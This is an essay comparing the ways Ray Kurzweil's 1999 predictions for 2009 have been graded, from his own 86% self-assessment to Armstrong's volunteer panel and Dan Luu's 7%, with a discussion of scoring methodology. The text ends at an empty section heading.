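# How to score Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and what the score says about AI timelines

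## The predictions for 2009 and the rival scores

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has published predictions about technology, with dates, since 1990. He built the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface, used it in a reading machine for the blind, and later developed commercial speech recognition systems. He is best known for three books on the future of computing: *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and two earlier ones, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In them he argues that computing power grows predictably enough to estimate when machines will match people. He expects a computer to pass for a human by 2029, and he places the singularity, the period in which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, around 2045.

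Readers could not check those dates when Kurzweil announced them, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has a chapter about life in 2009 that they could check once that year was over. Both admirers and sceptics used it as evidence of how far to trust his other predictions, though they disagreed about how accurate it was. Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86% or better, while a panel of volunteers put it at 42%.

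### The book and its chapter on 2009

Kurzweil has said he wrote the book in 1996 and 1997, and in a statement in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he says it was published at the end of 1998. He was therefore predicting 12 or 13 years ahead. Most graders assume ten years, an easy mistake because the chapter itself compares the portable computers of 2009 with notebooks "of ten years earlier".

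The chapter is titled "2009". In the text reprinted by the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, Kurzweil begins by saying that people overestimate what the short term will bring and underestimate the long term, and that because change is speeding up, even one decade now counts as long. He then writes "It is now 2009" and describes the world in the present tense. He covers ten subjects, starting with the computer itself and ending with philosophy, and including education, warfare and medicine. Later chapters do the same for 2019, 2029 and 2099.

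*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) reprints the 2009 predictions one at a time, and they vary a good deal in boldness. One of the plainest is "Individuals primarily use portable computers." A bolder one is that personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. Another, bolder still, is that "people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", which exchange data over a "body LAN", a local network that a person carries around. Kurzweil also predicted self-driving cars: "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." The car's computer locks on to control sensors in the highway, and the driver can sit back. Local roads remain mostly conventional.

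Kurzweil attached no probabilities to these predictions. If a forecaster gives some predictions a 90% chance and others 30%, a grader can check whether about nine in ten of the first group came true. Kurzweil used the present tense for his predictions about both the laptop and the intelligent road, so they sound equally certain. Only words like "primarily", "commonly" and "typically" indicate degree, and he did not define them.

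Each chapter ends with a dialogue between Kurzweil and an imagined reader, which also makes it harder to tell what he predicted. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie says Kurzweil has it both ways on cancer. The main text only suggests that angiogenesis inhibitors, a class of antitumour drugs, would help to reduce cancer. In the dialogue, his interviewer from the future reports that bioengineered treatments, especially these drugs, have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer, and Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that.

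Kurzweil also didn't number his predictions, so every grader has had to decide where one ends and the next begins. Kurzweil first counted 108 and later 147. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 paragraphs of prediction and later split the text into 172 statements. Because of this finer division, the grading behind Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) treated the sentences about intelligent roads and conventional local roads as two items, so a grader could mark the daring one false and the safe one true.

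### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that basic measures of information technology, such as how much computation a dollar buys or how much data a network can carry, follow predictable exponential curves. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* years. For the price-performance of computation, Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that growth is "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time itself gets shorter.

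Kurzweil's explanation is that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Any single technique follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they needed a replacement and turned to transistors, then to integrated circuits. Kurzweil therefore treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, as the fifth in a line of techniques going back to the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. He expects three-dimensional chips to replace it.

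Kurzweil says the law applies only to information technologies, not to trends such as the number of blades on a razor, and that it can't be used to predict which company or technical standard will win. He does apply it to biology, because he thinks the sequencing of the genome turned medicine into an information technology.

On curves like these, a few years matter a great deal. Kurzweil reports that the number of nodes on the Internet was doubling every year. At that pace the number grows about a thousandfold in ten years and about eight thousandfold in thirteen, so a grader who counts from 1999 underestimates the change Kurzweil was trying to foresee. The same arithmetic works against him when a prediction comes true late. He forecast a 20-petaflop supercomputer (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009, but IBM was building one for 2012. That three-year delay was a large gap in computing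 power, since by his own essay's account IBM's machine would run nearly eight times as fast as the fastest machine then in existence.

Kurzweil describes his forecasts since the 1980s as a public track record "based on the law of accelerating returns", and he treats the 2009 predictions as a test of that law. He adds, though, that his most important predictions may be the ones implicit in his graphs. An engineer can use a curve for computing power to estimate when a pocket-sized machine will be fast enough to take dictation, but not whether the software will work or whether people will want to talk to a machine when they could type. Many of the statements in the chapter are about habits of that sort, so they may turn out right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the curve.

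### How the quarrel unfolded

Readers began scoring the predictions before the deadline. In 2008 a member of the ImmInst forum, a site for people interested in life extension, compiled a list of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, reposted it that December as *Disappointment in the Future*. One commenter found 9 of 31 items right on a generous reading of the terms and 2 of 31 on a stricter one. Another gave Kurzweil 6 out of 7 on purely technical predictions but only 5 out of 24 on social and economic ones. These are casual tallies of a paraphrased list, and some readers objected that it was too early to judge. Still, much of the later dispute was also about how strictly to read the terms, a choice that more than quadrupled the first commenter's score.

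Another commenter said that a proper scoring would need a probability for each prediction and someone else's forecasts of the same things, but nobody had either.

In *Newsweek* in 2009, the journalist Daniel Lyons reviewed some of the predictions and called the misses "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that the technology in question was a few years off at most, and pointed to the IBM supercomputer. His reply survives as the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*.

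The first overall score came out of a similar exchange. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who ran the blog *Accelerating Future* and by Rennie's account seemed to admire Kurzweil, listed seven predictions that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. He wrote that 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three more were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one, which he described as tongue in cheek, was just wrong.

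Kurzweil's promised full analysis appeared as the long essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*. It is dated October 2010 but mentions a Samsung announcement from that December, so he must have kept revising it. He now counted 147 predictions, of which he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Since January, the total had risen by 39, the number entirely correct by 26 and the number partially correct by 14. His headline figure fell from 94% to 86%, although he was still grading his own predictions from the same book.

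Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, published his critique in December 2010, when he had seen only the January figures. He complained that the clearest successes often lacked originality and that most of the other predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Kurzweil objected, emphasizing the word "foolproof" in the article. The magazine then explained that an editor had inserted the word after Rennie reviewed the text.

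In March 2012, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* published an article whose title described the predictions for 2009 as "mostly inaccurate". He discussed 12 of them. The New Atlantis highlighted his verdict on the forecast that better computers would bring continued economic expansion and falling prices beyond the computer industry. Knapp judged it "wrong in every way", citing the collapse of the technology bubble and the stagnant decade that followed. Kurzweil responded within a day, referring readers to a "detailed and carefully researched" 148-page report that supported his accuracy. The New Atlantis complained that he did not mention having written the report himself, though he calls it "my report" later in the same reply.

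Every earlier grader was either Kurzweil himself or someone who had picked which predictions to discuss. Armstrong tried to avoid both problems. In 2012 he drew ten paragraphs at random and graded them himself. He then recruited volunteers, mostly through LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, and published their verdicts in January 2013. A parallel group assessed the same statements on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good deeds. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included the book as one of its five case studies.

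The lowest and most recent score is 7%, which the software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil in *Futurist predictions*, a 2022 comparison of several well-known futurists' records.

### The scores side by side

| Grader | Items | Rule on lateness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, reply to Anissimov, 2010 | 108 predictions | Counts if due within a few years | 102 of 108 (94%) correct or essentially correct |
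| Kurzweil, long essay, 2010 | 147 predictions | Counts if true in 2010 or 2011 | 127 of 147 (86%) correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong, own sample, 2012 | 10 paragraphs, drawn at random from 63 | Counts if true by the end of 2011 | 5 true to some extent, 4 false to some extent, 1 unclassifiable |
| Armstrong's panel, 2013 | 172 statements, 531 judgements | Counts if true by 2011 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
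| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 statements, 204 judgements | Counts if true by 2011 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 entries from a Wikipedia list | No extra time | 4 of 59 (7%) |

Luu's figure is based on a Wikipedia list of predictions from several of Kurzweil's books, with dates from 1985 to 2019, so it is not a score for 2009 specifically. Fifteen of the entries are for 2009 and about forty are for 2019, a year for which Kurzweil's expectations were much wilder. Luu also left out entries that seemed too vague to judge. Including the three most arguable ones would have made the score 7 of 62, or 11%.

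The other rows are closer to one another, though they do not count the same thing. Kurzweil's percentages are shares of predictions, while the panel's 42% is a share of judgements, so a statement graded by five people counts five times as much as one graded by a single person. Armstrong also averaged across the nine volunteers, so that the busiest would not dominate, and got almost the same answer. Partial successes are a bigger problem for the comparison, because the panel's 42% includes everything its members called "weakly true", whereas Kurzweil's 86% leaves out the 17 predictions he considered partially correct. With those included, he counted 144 of the 147 as at least partly true.

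Lateness cannot account for much of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the panel's, though critics have made a good deal of it. Without the 12 predictions he rated "essentially correct", Kurzweil's score for himself would still be 78%. According to Armstrong's companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), the panel was also told to allow a two-year grace period, to 2011, which is where Kurzweil's own rule ends. The Youtopia volunteers had the same grace period and nearly all the same other instructions, yet they scored him 12 points lower than the panel did. Most of the disagreement must come from how people interpreted the predictions and what they believed about the gadgets and habits of 2009.

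## Kurzweil's case for a high score, and the replies

Kurzweil defended the 2009 predictions twice in 2010, first in his January letter to Anissimov and then at length in the essay. The three outright failures he admitted in the letter appear to be the three he marks "wrong" in the essay: that people would create most text by speaking, that cars would steer themselves along intelligent highways, and that Microsoft (described only as a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line") would be worth over a trillion dollars.

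He has good evidence for some of his other predictions. He predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By 2009 a $500 Nvidia graphics card reached 0.9 trillion at its peak, which left $500 for the rest of the machine, and a similarly priced ATI card reached two trillion. He predicted palm-sized machines that would read print aloud to blind people, and his own company began selling one in 2008. He also predicted that telephone communication would be mainly wireless. By 2009 an estimated 67% of the world's people used mobile phones and about 18% used fixed lines. In the 2012 reply to Knapp that 33rd Square reprinted, Kurzweil calls his predictions about the capacity and price-performance of information technology "very accurate", and the result for the trillion-calculation PC supports that claim.

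Few critics disagree with predictions like these. For the disputed predictions, Kurzweil argues that critics misread his words, treat slightly late predictions as false, and discuss only the failures.

### What "common" and "computer" mean

Kurzweil says that by "common" he did not mean that most people would have something. He also says "personal computer" should cover more than what shops sold under that name in 2010. He counts an iPod or a phone because it has a processor and serves one person. The book gives this reading some support, because Kurzweil described portable computers that would make phone calls, monitor the body and give directions, which sounds more like a smartphone than a laptop.

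For example, Kurzweil grades his prediction about computers in clothing and jewelry as correct. He cites iPods worn on sleeves, health monitors woven into undergarments, hearing aids, an Adidas running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole that adjusts its firmness, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The shoe fits the prediction well, but the jacket doesn't, since a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the coat. The prediction also named rings and earrings, but he gives no example of either under that heading.

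Kurzweil grades his prediction of a dozen networked computers per person "essentially correct". He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer. Many of these contain more than one processor, so he gets "close to a dozen". He then counts each core, a separate processing unit on a chip, as a computer, and expects cores to push the total past twelve very soon. By that method, replacing a single-core phone with an eight-core one adds seven computers. In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie accepts for the sake of argument that music players and chip-enabled credit cards are computers, but asks how many people carry a dozen of them, and how many of the devices are networked beyond a phone and its wireless earpiece.

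A broad definition can also make a prediction true before anyone makes it. Rennie's example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. They plainly did not. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of their functions, that was already happening when he spoke, since the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had come out in 2002.

The exact wording sometimes favors Kurzweil. He predicted that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. Critics called this false because hardly anyone wore them. Kurzweil fairly replied that he had not said they would be common, and he pointed to retinal displays that some US Army units had used for several years. Rennie objects that Kurzweil reads the prediction so literally here but dismisses literal readings elsewhere as "myopic". Either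 approach could be reasonable if he applied it throughout, but he chooses between them for each prediction, knowing how things turned out.

Kurzweil changed the claim he was defending about three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers. He had predicted that they would be "commonly used" and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. In the January letter, as Rennie quotes it, he wrote that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today are in fact 3D chips". In the essay, he says this only of semiconductors for camera sensors and MEMS, which are microscopic mechanical devices built on chips, but he still grades the prediction correct. He also cites a forecast that 3D chips with vertical connections through the silicon would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. That figure covers only one method of stacking, so it does not disprove his claim about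 sensors, but it is odd evidence that 3D chips were common in 2009. Rennie used a 2008 market survey with similar numbers, about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015, and concluded that the chips were still a niche product.

In several less famous items, too, Kurzweil's evidence falls short of the prediction he was grading:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | Evidence he gives |
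|---|---|---|
| Phone calls routinely include high-resolution moving images | Correct | Skype and a one-way AT&T service, though most US wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls |
| At least half of all transactions take place online | Correct | Mostly banking and trading in shares, bonds and currencies |
| The average household has more than a hundred computers | Essentially correct | An estimated average of about 30 per home, plus about three dozen in a car |
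| Spare computing power on the Internet forms virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain | Correct | Folding@home, the most powerful such network, at 3.9 petaflops; he puts the brain at 20 |
| Many flying weapons are the size of small birds, or smaller | Essentially correct | A reconnaissance drone with a 4.5-foot wingspan, and smaller craft still in development |

Kurzweil also mentions, for the brain-sized network, an estimate that Google had between 20 and 100 petaflops of computing power, but this came from Google's own servers, not spare capacity on other people's machines.

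### Speech, the economy and medicine

Kurzweil made the forecast about speech twice and gave it two different grades. He rated it "partially correct" in the section on computers, where he had written that people would create the majority of text with dictation software, but "wrong" in the section on education, where he had written that "most textual language is created by speaking". He gave much the same explanation both times, that dictation had just become popular on phones but did not account for most text.

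Knapp said the speech prediction was "not even close". Kurzweil replied on 33rd Square that people commonly dictated messages to their phones, and that speaking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, also counted as creating text. These examples show that dictation was popular by 2012, but the prediction was that most text would be created by speech, and Kurzweil had already marked one version of it wrong.

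He was more confident about the economy. He had predicted that "despite occasional corrections" the decade to 2009 would bring "continuous economic expansion and prosperity" because of the knowledge content of products and services. Kurzweil calls this "clearly correct" and prints a table of US output. The economy grew about 20% after inflation between 1999 and 2009, and shrank only in 2009. Output per person grew 9.5%, or about 0.9% a year, and fell in both 2008 and 2009.

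Knapp judged a different sentence "wrong in every way", the one that credits the expansion to computer technology. The New Atlantis quotes him as also suggesting that better computers helped make the financial collapse possible by enabling the instruments behind it. He described the period as a decade of stagnation, which is too strong for the output figures, though less so for output per person. Kurzweil's grade depends on treating the 2008 recession as an occasional correction. It also depends on information technology having caused the growth, and a table of national output can't show that.

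Kurzweil's evidence for his prediction about medicine has a similar gap. He predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer, heart disease and other problems. He accused Knapp of wrongly equating bioengineering with gene therapy, and cited a stem cell treatment for damaged hearts. The essay's figures show US cancer deaths falling from about 201 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178 in 2007, but they don't show that bioengineering caused the decline. Kurzweil names better imaging as a major reason, and says the effect of new drugs aimed at specific mutations will show up only in statistics after 2007.

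### When late counts as right

Kurzweil's second argument is that he was predicting by decade, so a critic should not fail him for missing by a year or two. This reasoning would support a wider margin than he asks for. If his dates stand for decades, a prediction that came true in 2013 would still be closer to 2009 than to 2019.

However, he has defined "essentially correct" differently each time. In the January letter it meant true within a few years, in the essay it meant likely to come true "in the next year or couple of years", and in the reply to Knapp it meant true in 2010 or 2011. He gives no expected date for several of the 12 items with this grade. One is the prediction that humans would generally be "far removed from the scene of battle". He supports it by noting that American tanks and aircraft fire from many miles away, which suggests the prediction was already nearly true rather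 than late.

More broadly, Kurzweil argues that his critics said his predictions were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true, so even if an event arrives slightly late, he thinks his view of the future has held up better than theirs. As an illustration, he cites his 2002 bet with Mitch Kapor, a computing pioneer, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could pass for a human in written conversation. The two men negotiated detailed rules for the test, and the $20,000 stake goes with interest to a foundation of the winner's choice.

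In a film Kurzweil was making, an AI character named Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but he thinks his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor's objection to imply that a machine would need centuries to pass, if it ever did, rather than four more years.

If Ramona passed the Turing test in 2033, that would strongly support Kurzweil's claim that machines will pass eventually, or within a lifetime, but he would still lose the bet, which is on whether a machine will pass by 2029. A grader of the 2009 predictions faces the same issue, because each prediction has a date, and a critic may reject the date without thinking the technology impossible. The bet has three years left, so Kapor cannot have won yet, and Kurzweil can win early only if a machine passes under the agreed rules.

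Kurzweil's prediction of a 20-petaflop supercomputer looks much worse when the miss is measured in computing power rather than years. By IBM's schedule, he was off by about three years. But IBM's Roadrunner, the working machine he cites, ran at a little over one petaflop, nearly twenty times slower than he had predicted. Even the Chinese machine that held the record in late 2010 was about eight times too slow.

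The shortfall and the delay measure the same error. If a machine falls short by a factor of *r* and computing power doubles every *T* years, the delay is *T* × log₂(*r*). With a doubling every year, a shortfall of eight times is a delay of three years, and a shortfall of twenty times is a little over four. The delay matters more to someone who wants to know when a technology will arrive, and three years is not a bad error for a forecast made 12 or 13 years ahead. The factor of twenty would have mattered to anyone who had planned to run a 20-petaflop program in 2009. Still, 2012 is outside the 2010–2011 window that Kurzweil described to Knapp, so by that rule the supercomputer prediction should not have counted as essentially correct.

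A delay is easier to excuse when a machine is already under construction and depends mainly on faster hardware, which was not the case for intelligent roads. In 2010 Kurzweil marked that prediction wrong and "about ten years off", citing Google's test cars and experts who expected driverless technology to reach consumers in about ten years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public on city streets in 2020 but did not offer them on freeways until November 2025. Kurzweil had expected highways to be automated first, while local roads were still mostly conventional.

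### Seven failures out of 108

Kurzweil's third argument is that his critics cherry-pick. He had already made this complaint about Anissimov's list, and in the essay he makes it about a commentator who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones.

Kurzweil is right about the totals. If Anissimov was correct about all seven failures and every other prediction came true, Kurzweil would have scored 101 out of 108, or 93.5%, almost exactly the 94% he claimed. A list of seven failures therefore can't show that his record was poor. The objection applies more strongly to Knapp, who condemned most of the predictions in his article's title but discussed only 12 of the 147. Even if he was right about all 12, that would show only that 8% were wrong.

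But Anissimov's complaint, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum, was that he had not seen Kurzweil "straight-up admit that he was wrong," and he thought doing so on some of these points would do Kurzweil good. How many other predictions Kurzweil made doesn't affect whether those seven came true. Kurzweil also defended individual predictions, including the one about 3D chips, and the strength of each defense depends on the evidence for it.

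The objection also assumes that the 108 predictions, and later the 147, are a fair count, but many of them overlap. Kurzweil grades four predictions about reading and navigation devices for the blind as correct, and his main evidence for all four is the same product from his own company. He also splits single sentences into separate predictions. He rates "Virtually all communication is digital and encrypted" partially correct, and the rest of the sentence, "with keys available to government authorities", correct. He does not always split them to his own advantage. He keeps the intelligent highways and the conventional local roads together and marks the whole item wrong, when he could have claimed the local roads as a success.

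Splitting or merging items like these can raise or lower a percentage without changing any judgement about what happened in 2009. The complaint about selection also doesn't show that the predictions Anissimov left out were correct, and Kurzweil still relied on his own grades for that.

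## The case for grading the predictions as written

Armstrong read Kurzweil's essay only after grading ten of the predictions himself, and he noticed that Kurzweil had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favor. He thought Kurzweil might be twisting the predictions, seeing them differently in hindsight, or relying on a meaning he had intended but not written. Armstrong saw no way for an outsider to tell which, so he graded the predictions as written. He argued that a prediction in a published book is a form of communication, and that if an author means something he hasn't spelled out, the fault is the author's.

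A forecaster therefore gets no credit for ambiguity. Kurzweil wrote that the size of the underclass "appears to be stable". Armstrong pointed out that the American underclass had grown if measured by relative income but shrunk if measured by educational attainment. He refused to average the two and call the prediction right, as a lenient grader might, because either definition would probably have made the sentence false if Kurzweil had stated it.

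He treated "virtual experience software" the same way. If Kurzweil meant virtual reality, people did not have it. If he meant video games with better graphics, much of the paragraph was already true in 1999.

One reader of the later results reasonably objected that when a grader misunderstands a prediction, the misreading is more likely to be false than true, since most things one could say about the future are false. Unclear writing therefore lowers a forecaster's score even if what the forecaster meant was right. That is a good reason not to treat a strict score as a measure of Kurzweil's private foresight. But someone who bought the book in 1999 had only the text to go on, and would have misread it too.

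### Ten paragraphs drawn at random

Armstrong used random numbers to choose his ten paragraphs. He allowed the same two extra years as his later panel, and he took no account of how easy a prediction was, since hindsight makes old ideas look obvious. One of the readers who graded the same ten in the comments explained each verdict:

| Paragraph | Armstrong | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless components | Weakly true | False |
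| Dictation software | False | False |
| Spoken interfaces | Weakly true | False |
| Computers in schools | True | Weakly true |
| Students' own computers | Weakly false | False |
| Reading machines for the blind | True | False, with some doubt |
| Walking machines for paraplegics | True, but late | True enough |
| Intelligent roads | False | False |
| The underclass | Unclassifiable | False |
| Virtual experience software | Weakly false | False |

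Armstrong found five of the ten predictions true to some extent. The strict reader put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%, depending on whether "weakly true" counts. Another reader gave him 4 out of 10 and thought that was generous.

The wide gaps between these totals come from disagreements over very few paragraphs. The reader who gave 4 out of 10 differed from Armstrong on only two, spoken interfaces and the underclass, and called both false. The strict reader, who gave 2 out of 10, also rejected wireless components and the reading machines. Nobody in this group defended the intelligent roads or the dictation software.

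Ten paragraphs is also a small sample. Armstrong worked out how much it could tell him by supposing that each prediction had the same unknown probability *p* of being true, and that every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand. With five true, four false and one counted half each way, the probability of a given *p* is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴ = p⁵(1 − p)⁴.

With the unclassifiable paragraph excluded, the average value of *p* is 6/11, or about 55%, and there is a 95% chance that *p* lies between roughly 26% and 81%. Kurzweil's 86% is above that range, at the 99th percentile. After Armstrong changed two verdicts in Kurzweil's favor, 86% was still at the 94th percentile. So an unlucky sample of ten is a poor explanation for the gap if we accept Armstrong's verdicts, which Kurzweil would dispute.

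### Partly right

According to the strict reader, the two disagreed because Armstrong rated a paragraph "weakly true" when most of it was sound, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right. Armstrong was surprised, because he had thought he was being too hard on Kurzweil.

The paragraph on wireless components shows how much this matters. Kurzweil writes "Cables are disappearing" (reprinted in Rad Geek People's Daily's *Claim Chowder*, 2009) and lists five components that communicate by short-distance wireless: pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard". Armstrong looked around an office full of cables but agreed that wireless parts had become more common, and marked the paragraph weakly true. Another reader checked each component and found Kurzweil wrong about displays, mostly wrong about pointing devices, printers and keyboards, and right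 about microphones, though several people then argued about the microphones.

A grader who looks only at the direction of change can accept Kurzweil's paragraph on wireless components. One who scores each component separately would give it about one out of five, and one who requires every part to be true would fail it. The last rule is harsh on forecasters who add detail. If each of five components had an independent 80% chance of going wireless, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real chances were not independent, because cheap wireless chips would help all five, but each extra item still made the whole list less likely to come true. Each item also made the prediction more informative, so a list that comes true deserves more credit than a vague remark about cables.

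In the next disputed paragraph, Kurzweil wrote that "language user interfaces", programs that understand spoken requests, would be ubiquitous. They would be quite responsive and precise for simple purchases and enquiries, though narrow in scope. They would often have an animated personality, so that making a reservation would feel like a video call with a simulated person.

Armstrong called this a near-perfect description of Siri, apart from the animation, but deducted some credit for the word "ubiquitous". Siri came out as an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple built it into the phone in October 2011, so it counts in Kurzweil's favor only because of the extra two years. The strict reader noted that the assistants had no faces and that talking to them was nothing like a video call. The reader also rang a local cinema, whose automated line had trouble recognizing the names of towns and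 films from a short list. Someone else doubted that Siri could count as ubiquitous when fewer than half of teenagers had a smartphone.

Neither grader seems to have misread the paragraph. Armstrong asked whether Kurzweil had foreseen something like Siri, and the strict reader asked whether the world of 2011 matched the description.

Splitting a paragraph into sentences reduces this problem, because a grader can accept one claim and reject the next. The strict reader expected Kurzweil to score higher that way. But splitting can lower a score when several claims depend on one another. A forecaster who makes nine true predictions and one false one scores 90%. If a grader divides the false one into four statements that all needed the same invention, the score drops to 9 out of 13, or 69%.

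### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

For the larger test, on the 172 statements, Armstrong asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered, and nine of them judged statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how each of the nine worked through the statements in a separate random order, rating each one true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. The random order stopped volunteers from picking the statements they had opinions about, and they departed from it only three times. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements, and one judged all 172.

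Armstrong told the graders to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. They had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to that person. He also warned them about predictions that seem to fit an event only after it has happened. "Two mighty towers will fall" sounds like September 11, but before the attacks it could have meant the decline of two institutions, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

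He also told them not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" counts as true. This fits poorly with the test of profit. One volunteer had to mark as true the statement that local roads would remain conventional, though nobody could have made money from knowing it. The volunteer complained that it was only trivially true.

The nine volunteers made 531 judgements. Armstrong and colleagues report 146 of them as true, 82 as weakly true, 58 as undecided, 73 as weakly false and 172 as false. The score depends on which of these a grader counts:

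| What counts as correct | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only "true" | 146 of 531 | 27% |
| "True" and "weakly true" | 228 of 531 | 43% |
| The same, with undecided judgements dropped | 228 of 473 | 48% |
| Anything except a flat "false" | 359 of 531 | 68% |

The published figure of 42% is the second row, one point lower because it adds two percentages that Armstrong had already rounded.

The last row counts even "weakly false" as a success, which is far too generous for a fair score, yet it is still well below 86%. Partial credit therefore can't explain the whole gap. The volunteers called a statement flatly false in 32% of their judgements, whereas Kurzweil marked only 3 of his 147 predictions wrong. How the text was divided probably matters less here than it did for the ten paragraphs, since 147 and 172 are similar counts. Both sides also allowed for lateness, so most of the gap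 comes from disagreement about what the sentences meant and what the world was like by 2011.

The Youtopia volunteers were harsher, with 41% of their judgements false and another 16% weakly false. They chose which statements to work on and could see earlier verdicts, so Armstrong and colleagues give their result less weight. Most statements had only one volunteer judge. The volunteers also weren't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbors, so one who had just rejected the statement about intelligent roads might have been less inclined to give Kurzweil credit for the one about ordinary roads. That could account for some of the 12-point difference between the groups, though nobody tested it.

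### What the panel could have got wrong

The panel averaged about three judgements per statement, and one always came from the same volunteer, who judged every statement. This is enough for a rough overall score but not for a firm verdict on any particular prediction.

The volunteers may also not have known what was on sale. A reader discussing the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that graders tend to underestimate how far new technology has spread, while Kurzweil tends to overestimate it. There is some evidence for the first half of this in the earlier test. The strict reader admitted to having nearly failed the walking machines out of ignorance, before following a link that Armstrong had supplied. The same reader doubted that a cheap handheld reading machine existed, although Kurzweil's company already had a handheld one on sale by 2009. (Armstrong put such products at around $600,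 so "cheap" was open to argument.)

The reader who raised this problem also suggested measuring it by showing graders Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and seeing how many changed their minds. That would have been worth doing, because if the graders had kept most of their "false" verdicts, Kurzweil could not have blamed those verdicts on ignorance.

It is also unclear which way the volunteers leaned. People on a futurology forum may like Kurzweil's ideas, while people on LessWrong may pride themselves on being hard to impress. All the volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading. A commenter on the first test had recommended hiring independent graders who did not know. As a further control, the commenter had suggested having one group judge "Technology X will be ubiquitous" and another judge "Technology X will not be ubiquitous", with nobody seeing both.

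If everyone understood "ubiquitous" in the same way and knew the facts, the shares accepting the prediction and its opposite would add up to 100%. The commenter expected a higher total, as in experiments where people accept horoscopes that could fit anybody. If 60% accepted the prediction and 55% its opposite, the extra 15 points would show how readily graders agree with vague statements. Armstrong's instructions might lower the total, since a grader who gives no credit for ambiguity could reject both versions. Either result would have been useful, but the panel saw only the original predictions.

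### When a near miss is a miss

Luu, whose 7% is the lowest score, thinks even the panel was too generous. Luu counts a prediction that is only "weakly true" as false as written, which would reduce the panel's score to 27%. Luu also objects to adding up all the judgements, because this gives more weight to statements with more judges. The random order makes this less serious, since no kind of statement was more likely than another to get extra judges.

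Luu's description of the panel doesn't match Armstrong's. Luu counts eight raters and 506 ratings, and says that Armstrong was the one who rated everything. Armstrong reports nine volunteers and 531 judgements, and thanks one of the volunteers for judging all 172 statements. The counts in his five categories add up to 531, so his figures are better to use.

Strict grading can lower a forecaster's score by about a third or more. Luu graded nine of the predictions about the software industry that the programmer Steve Yegge, a forecaster Luu admires, published in 2004. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 as written, but thought the score would be 7 or 8 with the kind of partial credit that futurists often receive.

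Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia's summaries, which sometimes differ from what Kurzweil wrote. One summary says that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks it wrong because the sentence joins the sizes with "and", and only the last was true. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays "range from rings and pins and credit cards" to something as large as a thin book. His prediction still required a ring-sized computer, but it described a range of sizes, and the summary left out the high-resolution display.

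Luu also sometimes applies the rule inconsistently. Luu passes the prediction that people can talk to their computers because it is technically true, while calling it a "no" in spirit. Displays built into eyeglasses were also technically in use, but Luu fails that prediction because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. That is a sensible reason to be unimpressed, but it has more to do with how new the prediction was than with whether it came true.

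Luu counts four entries as correct, and some of them are safe predictions, such as continued world economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants. Both of these examples are for 2019, so they have no bearing on the 2009 predictions.

### Sentences without a threshold

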